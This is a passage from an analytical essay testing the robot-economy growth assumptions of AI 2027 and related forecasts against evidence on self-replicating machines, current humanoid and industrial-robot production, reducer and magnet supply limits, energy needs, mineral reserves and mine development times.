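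Populations of organisms also grow at full speed only briefly. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, but if a pair doubled its numbers every day for 60 days, the descendants would weigh over two billion tonnes, several times as much as all living people. Real populations run out of food or space long before that, so a doubling time measured in a laboratory holds only for a short period. A robot economy could also expand very quickly for a short period, but every supply it needed would have to grow at the same rate.

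The AI Futures Project replies that evolution worked under constraints that superintelligent designers wouldn't have. A plant or insect has to copy itself as a self-contained body, whereas an economy can divide the work among specialized factories and vehicles. This is a good reason not to treat biological speeds as a limit, as Forethought does when it calls days or weeks an "upper bound". A fast organism shows only that its speed is achievable, and a better design might be faster.

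The reply also weakens the analogy, because an organism's doubling time is weaker evidence about a robot economy that is less like an organism. A bacterium avoids shipping and missing parts by doing everything inside one cell. Today's economy already divides labour among specialized factories, and it takes about 20 years to double.

### Von Neumann's machines

Engineers have also studied self-copying machines directly. Von Neumann, whose growth equation underlies Binder's estimates, asked whether a machine could build another as complex as itself. There seemed to be a logical obstacle, because the machine needs a description of itself, and that description is part of the machine, so it must also contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

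Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe how his design avoids this. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together. Once the new body is complete, the machine copies the tape into it, so the tape never has to describe itself.

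Von Neumann later worked out a mathematical version on a grid of cells, each of which could be in any of 29 states, and proved that a pattern on the grid could reproduce itself. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but not how fast a physical machine could do it. The machine in the sea of parts also finds its complicated components ready-made, so it doesn't have to manufacture them.

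### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study team tried to design a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, lay a foundation of melted rock, and build more of itself under a roof of solar cells. The team assumed the seed would take one year to replicate, but called this a "strawman", a provisional figure to design around. As a rough check, it estimated that a seed able to make 100 tons of its own components in a year would weigh between 63 and 146 tons, a range that includes the planned 100 tons.

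It was also a working year. In the team's growth table each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the long lunar nights. If each factory built its own copy, the number of factories would double every two calendar years. If all of them worked together on the next one, the time to reach N factories would be

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N working years

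because the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on. For large N the number then doubles every 0.69 working years, or about 17 months on the calendar. Ten working years would produce more than 12,000 factories, compared with 512 if each built its copy alone.

Another estimate from the time gave a much shorter doubling time. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar plant that copies itself in 90 days, with about four tons of specialized or labour-intensive components from Earth for each copy. Sixty-four plants copying themselves at once would need about 256 tons of these components every 90 days. The number of plants could keep doubling only if the supply from Earth also doubled every 90 days.

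Freitas and Gilbreath call such imports "vitamin parts" and give electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that a plant could make 90–96% of what it needed. The last few per cent are disproportionately hard to produce. The team calculated that, for each kilogram of its own structure, a factory built from 18 chemical elements could get over 90% of its materials from at most 14 kg of lunar soil, but would need 45 kg to get everything. Matching the mix of 84 elements used in American industry would take 2,984 kg, and matching the materials in a human body would take over 107,000 kg, because lunar soil contains so little of some elements.

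Organisms reproduce quickly partly because they are made of materials found around them. The NASA team similarly recommended designing machines around the materials available on site. Superintelligent engineers could do the same on Earth, but they would have to replace many of the alloys and chemicals that existing factories use.

### Smaller machines and molecular assemblers

Forethought's nanotechnology stage relies on smaller things being quicker to build. Halving the length of a cube's sides cuts its surface area to a quarter and its volume to an eighth, which doubles its surface area per gram. Other things being equal, the smaller cube can take in its own weight in supplies in half the time. The machine shop that could copy itself in about five weeks at a fifth of normal size is faster for a related reason.

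But that extra surface also makes a small furnace lose heat faster relative to what it holds. The NASA team found that many parts of its factory were already close to the smallest size their designs allowed. One expert estimated that the acid plant, which extracted elements from soil, had to weigh at least about a ton. Much smaller factories would need different chemistry, probably more like that of cells.

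The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These tiny machines would build objects by positioning reactive molecules, and they could also build more assemblers. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that they were physically impossible. His objections appear as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems in an exchange between the two men printed in the chemistry magazine C&EN in 2003. In his view, an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so not enough of them would fit around a reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

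Drexler answered in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute that his assemblers had no such fingers and didn't need them. Enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells already put reactive molecules in place without fingers. This is a strong answer to the claim that no molecular machine can build things. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* likewise accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, because cells are full of such machines.

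The answer supports Drexler's broader vision less well, because ribosomes make proteins in water, which doesn't show that a similar machine could make steel, silicon chips or most other industrial products. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that was right, a forecast for 2029 requires a working assembler, not just an idea that has survived criticism.

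### When such doubling times could arrive

Fruit flies are good evidence that something can double in a day, but they don't help predict when engineers will build something that does. Birds, similarly, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane.

Forethought tries to connect today's robots to biological doubling times through experience curves, which relate falling costs to growing production. It estimates that robots could multiply about a billionfold before running short of solar energy. Extending the curves that far gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so at least the aggressive curve must fail before that point.

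The curves also imply a schedule. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every n doublings. It reaches an eighth of a year, or six and a half weeks, after

n × (1 + ½ + ¼) = 1.75n years

Davidson and Hadshar put n between one and five, so robots would take between 21 months and almost nine years to start doubling about as fast as rats. Counting from the end of 2028, they would reach that rate sometime between the autumn of 2030 and the autumn of 2037. In AI 2027's race ending, robots and factories have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

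Even with a faster initial doubling time of 7.6 months and n equal to one, the stock would grow only about 13-fold by the end of February 2030. The story seems to require growth closer to a thousandfold.

Superintelligence could beat these curves by inventing fast-copying machines without first building generations of ordinary robots. By mid-2028 in the race ending, the AIs have done a century's worth of thinking in six months. Fast replicators would also be unusually quick to test, because a design that copies itself in a day can go through 100 generations in little over three months. This possibility is the best reason to take an early date seriously, but an engineered alga that survives in a tank is a long way from an ecosystem that supplies rocket factories.

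AI 2027's figures for 2028 and Aschenbrenner's 30% don't depend on the biological argument. It matters for the period after 2028 in the race ending, where it is almost the only support for growth fast enough to fill the zones and much of the ocean by early 2030. Without it, and with no other acceleration, a thousandfold expansion starting at the end of 2028 would take until the spring of 2035 with a doubling every 7.6 months, or until the end of 2038 with one every year.

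## Robot manufacturing today and the limits set by factories and parts

The first million robots a month would have to come from factories and suppliers that already exist or could start up within about a year, however quickly robots might multiply in the 2030s. Epoch AI's April 2026 report, the source of the wartime growth figures, also estimates how many robots the world makes today and which parts would run out first if demand jumped.

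### How many robots the world makes

The monthly figures below are the yearly ones divided by twelve.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Per month | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 6,800 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 48,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |
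| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 2.8 million | 3.5 years |

A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate, or between nine and ten doublings. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that rate in the spring of 2030, even without superintelligence.

Humanoid production may not keep growing this fast, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work. Epoch AI calls the present pace "probably anomalous", and in its scenario the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027. The trend is still some evidence that fast growth could continue. Humanoid production has grown faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers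 have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines.

Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

Robotic arms do much of the work in today's factories, and their numbers grow slowly. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of them and the United States almost 38,500. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, about 7% a year, annual installations would double in ten years.

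Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from its competitor Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The head of another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

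Counts of humanoid robots depend partly on what qualifies as a humanoid. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) includes only robots taller than 140 cm that makers intend for commercial work. It puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Although these robots were intended for commercial work, the federation says most buyers wanted them for developing AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026).

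A single firm's counts are more useful for measuring growth. Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoids in 2025. For 2026, it counted over 16,000 in the third quarter alone and over 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 total and implies a doubling time of just under seven months. The anomalous trend has therefore nearly held for another year, and it has surprised forecasters. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

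Two companies, AgiBot in Shanghai and Unitree in Hangzhou, make most humanoid robots. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Unitree has since listed its shares in Shanghai. UBTech, a smaller maker, raised its 2026 target for factory humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*.

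Few of the robots go to factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that entertainment, research and the collection of training data still accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, which together amount to about 4,000 robots in six months, or 660 a month. The International Federation of Robotics says that many humanoids still need a human operator and that the business case in industry is weak.

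Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects about half a million, according to GDN Online. At either figure, shipments would roughly double each year from 16,000 in 2025. These are forecasts for an industry in which robots gradually become more useful, so they are of little use for predicting growth in a world with superintelligence. They do suggest how large the industry would be if superintelligence arrived late in the decade.

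### The large robot fleets of 2027

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 relies on the robot fleets and factories that Tesla and other companies are supposed to have built by 2027. The AI Futures Project mentions them mainly as a source of data that the AIs use to learn how to design better robots.

Tesla has been a poor example so far. Counterpoint credited it with nearly 5% of humanoid installations in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That would be a little under 800 robots. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia puts Tesla's total at a few hundred at most. Another estimate, in Vision of Humanity, is that all American makers combined sold fewer than 500. The counts may differ because robots that a company keeps for its own use are installed but not sold. In January 2026 Musk warned investors that production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would start very slowly,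 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

The world's fleet is larger. Counterpoint Research expected more than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2027 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Makers shipped about 54,000 between January 2025 and September 2026, so the total should pass 100,000 by the middle of 2027 even if output stops growing. The fleet is already much larger if it includes other kinds of robots, since companies bought 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025 alone.

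The premise looks reasonable as a claim about data but doubtful as a claim about factories. No earlier generation of engineers had 100,000 humanoids to learn from, and collecting data is one of the main reasons people buy them. But the whole industry made about 5,300 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026, while in the scenario, the first converted car plants make 100,000 robots a month.

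Most of the factories are also in China, while OpenBrain is American. The five largest makers are all Chinese and account for 86% of shipments. In the race ending, the million robots a month may be a joint total, and China could supply most of them. In the slowdown ending, an American company has to start with very little manufacturing capacity.

### Factories and workers

Epoch AI estimates that a company in China with unlimited money could probably have a new humanoid factory running in six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Building a factory more often takes ten to twelve months in China, and it takes two years or more in most Western countries.

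This is a good reason for an American company to convert car plants, as OpenBrain does. A full refit takes six to ten months. Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch from petrol cars to electric ones. If superintelligent managers needed only a third of the usual time, as Alexander and Kokotajlo assumed, a refit would take about nine to 14 weeks. That would leave little time for growth before the middle of 2028. Conversion saves much less time in China, where a new building takes no longer than a refit.

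To work out how much floor space robots need, Epoch AI looked at RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory that belongs to the American company Agility Robotics. Agility wants to make 10,000 humanoids a year there. Epoch AI guessed that the plant could really manage about 60% of that:

6,000 humanoids / 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. At the same density, a converted plant would make roughly one humanoid for each car it used to make, as AI 2027 assumes. The evidence for this is thin, because RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of Epoch AI's figure. Low demand could explain the difference, but nobody has run a humanoid factory at the assumed density.

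Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Based on battery and car plants, Epoch AI estimates that this would require 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. The estimate for operating staff could be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at its ratio of staff to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 790,000. Epoch AI mentions that RoboFab's plan implies more staff but expects larger plants to need fewer people per robot.

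Even 790,000 workers would be well under half the number who made American aircraft at the wartime peak. In AI 2027, many people are also looking for work because AIs have taken their office jobs, and most factory jobs need little training. Staffing would add cost and some delay, but it probably wouldn't make the schedule impossible.

### Why reducers run out first

Epoch AI compared the world's yearly output of each major robot part with the number one robot needs, and found no shortage of most parts. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Small motion sensors, bearings, batteries and wiring are similarly plentiful.

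The part closest to limiting robot production is the reducer, the precision gear between a robot's motor and its joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and multiplies the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of three types. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave reducers fit into wrists and fingers.

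The design that Epoch AI used has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and its figures imply about 12 strain wave reducers. The world makes roughly 3 million, 2 million and 12 million of these a year. A robot is incomplete if any of them is missing, so the scarcest type sets the limit:

- planetary: 3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year
- cycloidal: 2 million / 4 = 500,000
- strain wave: 12 million / 12 = 1 million

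Present supply could therefore support about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used reducers, but makers of industrial arms need them too. That limit is about 30 times the humanoid output of 2025 but only eight times the annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026. If output doubled every six months, the industry would reach the limit in early 2028, as OpenBrain starts converting car plants.

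Other parts would run short soon afterwards. The last column below shows AI 2027's 12 million robots a year divided by each limit, treating all the robots as humanoids.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present supply | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold |
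| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 9.6-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 4.8-fold |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4.8-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3.2-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6-fold |

Except for the reducer limit, these limits are probably too low, because many manufacturers don't publish their output. But solving the reducer shortage alone would not make 12 million humanoids a year possible.

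More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Epoch AI's design is a fairly cheap robot without dexterous fingers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If the total rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra ones were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that type, and present supply would support only about 214,000 robots a year. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines might not be able to make them.

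At least some of the dexterous robots in AI 2027 would need hands like these, but many factory jobs don't require them. Epoch AI notes that warehouses and light manufacturing can use simpler robots, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done very precise work with plain grippers. Designers can also leave out the legs. The Chinese company Galbot sells a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy industrial work, and the battery maker CATL accepted it for a production line in March 2026, as 杨 reports. A robot without legs needs fewer of the scarce planetary reducers, so a superintelligent designer aware of the shortage would presumably start from designs like this.

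Manufacturers can also make more reducers. The parts must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is demanding but far easier than making chips, and the work doesn't need a clean room. Chinese companies are already taking business from the established Japanese makers. They accept lower profits, invest heavily, and are close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve their designs quickly.

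Epoch AI expects reducer output under current plans to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand jumped suddenly, it considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. AI 2027 would need a 24-fold increase by the end of 2028 if its robots were all humanoids of Epoch AI's design. Achieving that in one year would mean doubling output about every two and a half months.

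American factories would also have trouble getting magnets. According to Vision of Humanity, China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators, and has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. In AI 2027, the robot build-up starts because of an arms race between the two countries, which is when China would be least willing to sell.

### Whether a whole supply chain can grow at once

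Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), an early criticism of Aschenbrenner, agrees that AI will soon outsmart people but not that robot factories would quickly follow. It argues that robots would have to mine and transport the materials for the factories, and that factories would have to build those robots too. A company can't greatly increase production of an advanced product unless the makers of all its components also expand, and each of them needs plans, approvals and people. The particle physics laboratory CERN, for example, spent $20 million and several years just on planning its next collider. The article concludes that a robot revolution will take "decades at best".

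The data on parts support the principle but not the timescale. To make 12 million humanoids a year, ten parts industries would have to grow between 2.6-fold and 24-fold, and a failure in any of them could hold up the rest. But this would take much less than rebuilding the world economy, because phones, cars and household appliances already use most of what goes into a robot, and companies already make all of these parts.

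Nautilus gives no calculation to support "decades". The comparison to a collider is weak, because no government has ever needed one urgently. The article also lists failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. But those were mostly about how soon AI would become intelligent, and Nautilus accepts that part of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

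The critique is stronger against what Aschenbrenner expects later. Making twelve million humanoids a year would be a small industry compared with car manufacturing, but factories that covered the Nevada desert would need far more steel, electricity and machinery than the world has to spare, so the industries that supply them would have to grow too. Binder's model includes those industries, and the whole economy takes several years to double for the first time in it. Epoch AI's analysis covers robot parts but not the machines that cut and grind reducer gears, which could also be in short supply.

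A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimates more specifically that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype that matches a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Starting from the roughly 54,000 humanoids shipped since the beginning of 2025, the stock would have to double every 11 months to reach 100 million in ten years, or every 17 months to reach a billion in 20 years. These doubling times are close to the 10 to 16 months that Epoch AI gives for the output of established robots after a demand shock. The sceptic and Epoch AI therefore disagree less about how fast robots can be manufactured than about when a good enough robot will exist.

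### Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2030

Epoch AI also applied the limits on factories and parts to its scenario of a demand shock at the end of 2027. Building factories and expanding the supply of parts would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production. The table gives annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Kind of robot | Achievable | Plausible | Only if things go very well |
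|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

In AI 2027's race ending, the world is producing robots at a rate of 12 million a year at the end of 2028. If they were all humanoids, that would exceed the range Epoch AI considers plausible for two years later. World production had already passed that rate before AI 2027 was published if small drones count as robots.

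AI 2027 also counts autonomous vehicles as robots. American plants already make about 850,000 vehicles a month, and the cameras for self-driving systems are plentiful. If a superintelligence wrote good enough driving software, these plants could supply most of a million robots a month without making any humanoids. The vehicles would be valuable, but they couldn't build more factories.

In the slowdown ending, most of the new robots work in factories and on construction sites. A fairer test might therefore be whether manufacturers could make at least 500,000 robots of that kind a month, half of the million. Factories now install about 50,000 industrial robots a month, so this would be a tenfold increase in an industry that has been growing about 10% a year. That is still far easier than a 750-fold increase in humanoids.

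The shortage of humanoids may also matter less at first because people could do much of the assembly work. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the scenario for focusing too much on humanoids when billions of people can already follow instructions. In 2028 a superintelligence would have far more human hands available than robotic ones, so it could put the scarce reducers into machines that do what people can't.

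Epoch AI assumes human managers and mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots. The second choice makes little difference for 2028, because robots could speed up construction and parts production only after companies had made many capable ones, and the supply of workers is not the main limit before then.

Leaving out direction by superintelligent AI makes a much larger difference. Alexander and Kokotajlo's threefold speed-up would shorten Epoch AI's three years to one, bringing the figures for the end of 2030 forward to the end of 2028. Humanoid output would then plausibly be 5 to 10 million a year, or 420,000 to 830,000 a month. Adding the plausible range for quadrupeds brings the total to between 1.1 and 2.1 million a month, enough to meet AI 2027's target without counting any drones or cars.

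The upper half of that range is doubtful, because both kinds of robot draw on the same supply of planetary reducers. Epoch AI's figures imply that each quadruped uses four and each humanoid six. Production at the lower ends of both ranges would require 62 million reducers a year, about 21 times present output. The upper ends would require 120 million, or 40 times present output, which is more than Epoch AI considers plausible even by 2030. For a 21-fold increase within one year, the AIs would have to speed up the gear makers and their machine-tool suppliers as much as the robot factories.

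## Energy and raw materials for a growing robot stock

Twelve million robots, a year's output at a million a month, would use little electricity themselves. If each drew 500 watts, a plausible figure for a working humanoid, together they would draw 6 gigawatts (GW). That is less than 0.5% of the capacity of American power plants (about 1,300 GW) and less than 0.1% of the world's (about 10,000 GW).

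The data centres that control the robots could use more power than the robots themselves. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 2.5 million AI chips in late 2025, and they draw 2 GW, or 800 watts each. If every robot needed one such chip, 12 million robots would add 9.6 GW. The factories, smelters and mines needed to build the robots would add an unknown amount. If the whole robot economy drew 30 GW at the end of 2028, that would be 6% of the roughly 500 GW that American plants generate on average, and OpenBrain could probably get it by outbidding other users.

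Powering the robot economy would soon get harder as it grew. In Binder's model of American industry, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. If that expansion began at the end of 2028 and all the extra power went to the robot economy, an economy that doubled every year would stay within the supply for more than four years. One that doubled every 7.6 months, the pace implied by AI 2027's acceleration of 1.5 orders of magnitude, would outgrow the supply in the spring of 2030. It would then have to take electricity from people or build power plants faster than Binder's model allows.

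### What the scenarios assume about resources

The AI Futures Project expects the robot economy to depend on human mines at first, but doesn't think raw materials would run out. It expects that by the time the robots need more than those mines can supply, millions of superintelligences will have found new deposits and better ways to exploit them. Robots might mine the seabed for rare minerals, and new chemical processes might get more out of ordinary ore. Energy would come from solar panels and possibly fusion. In the race ending of AI 2027, a few people still make a living in 2029 by collecting old equipment to sell for scrap.

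The project expects the robot economy to need its own materials once it is as large as the human economy. The robots would cost $360 billion a year. If the robot economy's total output at the end of 2028 were ten times that, it would be about 3% of world output. Five more doublings, at 7.6 months each, would make the two economies equal in early 2032. Relying on human mines until then is reasonable, and it would give the AIs about three years to open new ones.

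Binder also thinks resources alone couldn't prevent an industrial explosion. Mining is only about 1% of output, so if it became ten times as expensive, the same goods would cost about 9% more. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, though burning them would harm the climate.

This is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't cover delays. A factory that can't get copper has to stop, even if copper is a tiny part of its budget. Sulphuric acid, which companies use to process copper, lithium and rare earths, is a current example. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes it as "an important bottleneck" after disruption in the Middle East and new Chinese export controls. Most sulphur is a by-product of oil and gas processing, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). An economy that gave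 up oil and gas would need another source. Coal and gypsum contain enormous amounts of sulphur, but nobody has a cheap way to extract it.

Forethought leaves resource limits out of its basic growth calculation "for simplicity".

### Copper, lithium and steel

Geologists distinguish between reserves, which companies could mine profitably today, and resources, which also include deposits that may become worth mining later. If mines produce P tons of a mineral this year and their output doubles every year, reserves of R tons last

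log₂(1 + R/P) years

| Material | Mined in 2025 (tons) | Reserves (tons) | Years left at the 2025 rate | Years left if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 million | 980 million | 43 | 5.4 |
| Lithium | 290,000 (without the US) | 37 million | 128 | 7.0 |
| Rare earths | 390,000 | Over 85 million | 218 | 7.8 |

The last column shows how little difference a large reserve makes to an economy that doubles every year. Rare earth reserves would last five times as long as copper reserves at the present rate, but less than two and a half years longer if that rate doubled every year. The column isn't a forecast of when these materials would run out, because reserves grow as companies explore and prices rise.

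Copper is the most worrying of the three. Flanagan's *Copper* (2026) puts identified resources at 1.5 billion tons and undiscovered resources at 3.5 billion. People had mined about 600 million tons by 2015. If the robot economy used copper as the present economy does, each doubling of its size would require about as much copper as people had mined until then, and all 5 billion tons would be gone after about three doublings. Long before that, engineers would presumably switch to aluminium, which already replaces copper in power cables and much electrical equipment.

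Supply is already tight. World copper mining didn't grow in 2025. *Acid test*, an article on the trade site MINING.COM, reports that average ore grades have fallen 40% since 1991, so miners must process about two thirds more rock for each ton of copper. Expanding an existing mine costs 65% more than in 2020. Even without an industrial explosion, the IEA expects shortages of copper and lithium to last through 2035, according to The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains*.

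Lithium shows that mining can sometimes expand quickly. According to *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), output outside the United States rose 31% in 2025, a rate that would double it in 2.6 years. Mali's output grew twelvefold in a year after two new operations opened. But the price of lithium carbonate had already jumped from $11,700 a ton in 2021 to $63,700 in 2022, so it took two or three years for much of the new supply to follow the price rise that encouraged investment.

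The robots' own batteries would add little to world battery demand. Twelve million batteries of 2 kilowatt-hours each would store 24 gigawatt-hours. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) puts that demand at over 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than 60 times as much.

Solar power would need far more storage. An economy that drew one terawatt (TW), or 1,000 GW, around the clock would need 12 terawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 12-hour night. At about 100 grams of lithium per kilowatt-hour, those batteries would contain 1.2 million tons of lithium, equal to four years of present output. Sodium batteries would avoid the lithium shortage. The factories could also shut down at night, but running day and night is one of the advantages Forethought expects from factories without human workers.

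Steel is unlikely to delay the first robots. If each weighed 70 kg, 12 million would weigh 840,000 tons. According to USGS, American mills made 82 million tons of raw steel in 2025 and could have made about 105 million, so their idle capacity was about 27 times the robots' total weight. Iron is also abundant, at about 5% of the Earth's crust. Later, the limit would be the number of mills. The world makes 1.9 billion tons of steel a year, and each doubling of that output would require building as many mills as already existed.

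### Magnets and China's export controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, a few of which are used to make the strong, light magnets in robot motors. If each humanoid contained 3 kg of magnets that were 30% rare earths by weight, 12 million robots would need about 11,000 tons of rare earths, or 3% of what the world mined in 2025. The robots would need a larger share of the metals used in magnets, because mines also produce large amounts of cerium and lanthanum. Those two sell for under $2 a kilogram as oxides, compared with $73 for neodymium oxide, the main rare earth ingredient in the magnets.

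Dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot, are much scarcer. If they made up 1% of the magnets' weight, the robots would need 360 tons of them. In 2025, the United States imported only about 100 tons of all heavy rare earths combined, a group that includes both metals, not counting those in finished products. It imports all the heavy rare earths it uses, and all its direct terbium imports come from China.

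China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, and it refines more than 90% of the supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 its exporters have needed licences for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium. That October, China announced controls on five more, and on foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October measures after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The April licence requirement remains in force, though China has begun to give some exporters general permits. Dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA.

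Another Chinese rule, a ban on exporting goods with military uses to American military users, is more relevant to the arms race in AI 2027. That ban remains in place, although in November 2026 China extended the suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A factory that makes robots for the Pentagon would be an obvious target of the military-user ban.

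The United States is trying to build its own supply. In 2025 the government lent $150 million for a plant in California to separate heavy rare earths and approved a $465 million loan to a mine in Brazil. At least five companies were developing capacity to process heavy rare earths in the United States, but none had sustained commercial-scale production by the end of the year. Robot designers could also use weaker magnets, which would make motors heavier. The extra weight matters little in a machine bolted to the floor but much more in a humanoid's arm. China's controls could therefore delay an American build-up by months or more, while China could continue with its own.

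### How long it takes to open a mine

New mines take much longer to open than new factories. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, studied 232 deposits and found an average of 16 years from discovery to production. The 203 working mines averaged 14 years, while the 29 that had not yet opened were on track to average nearly 30. In the United States, the average is 29 years, longer than anywhere except Zambia, according to S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024).

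The delays have probably grown less than these studies suggest. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo 2025) found that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 had taken nearly three times as long as those opened in the 1990s. But the 2026 study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine in that sample that opened in 1999 could have taken nine years at most. If Manalo used the same rule, much of the increase comes from the choice of sample.

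Permits are the main cause of current delays, and governments can waive them. The Resolution copper mine in Arizona was due to open in 2030, 35 years after the deposit was discovered, and may now open in the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and the project has been through years of lawsuits and federal reviews. AI 2027's special economic zones would remove many of these obstacles. The AIs could also expand existing mines or start with deposits that companies have already found and studied. Even without these measures, lead times in another S&P Global study of 127 mines ranged from six to 32 years, so the average is well above the physical minimum.

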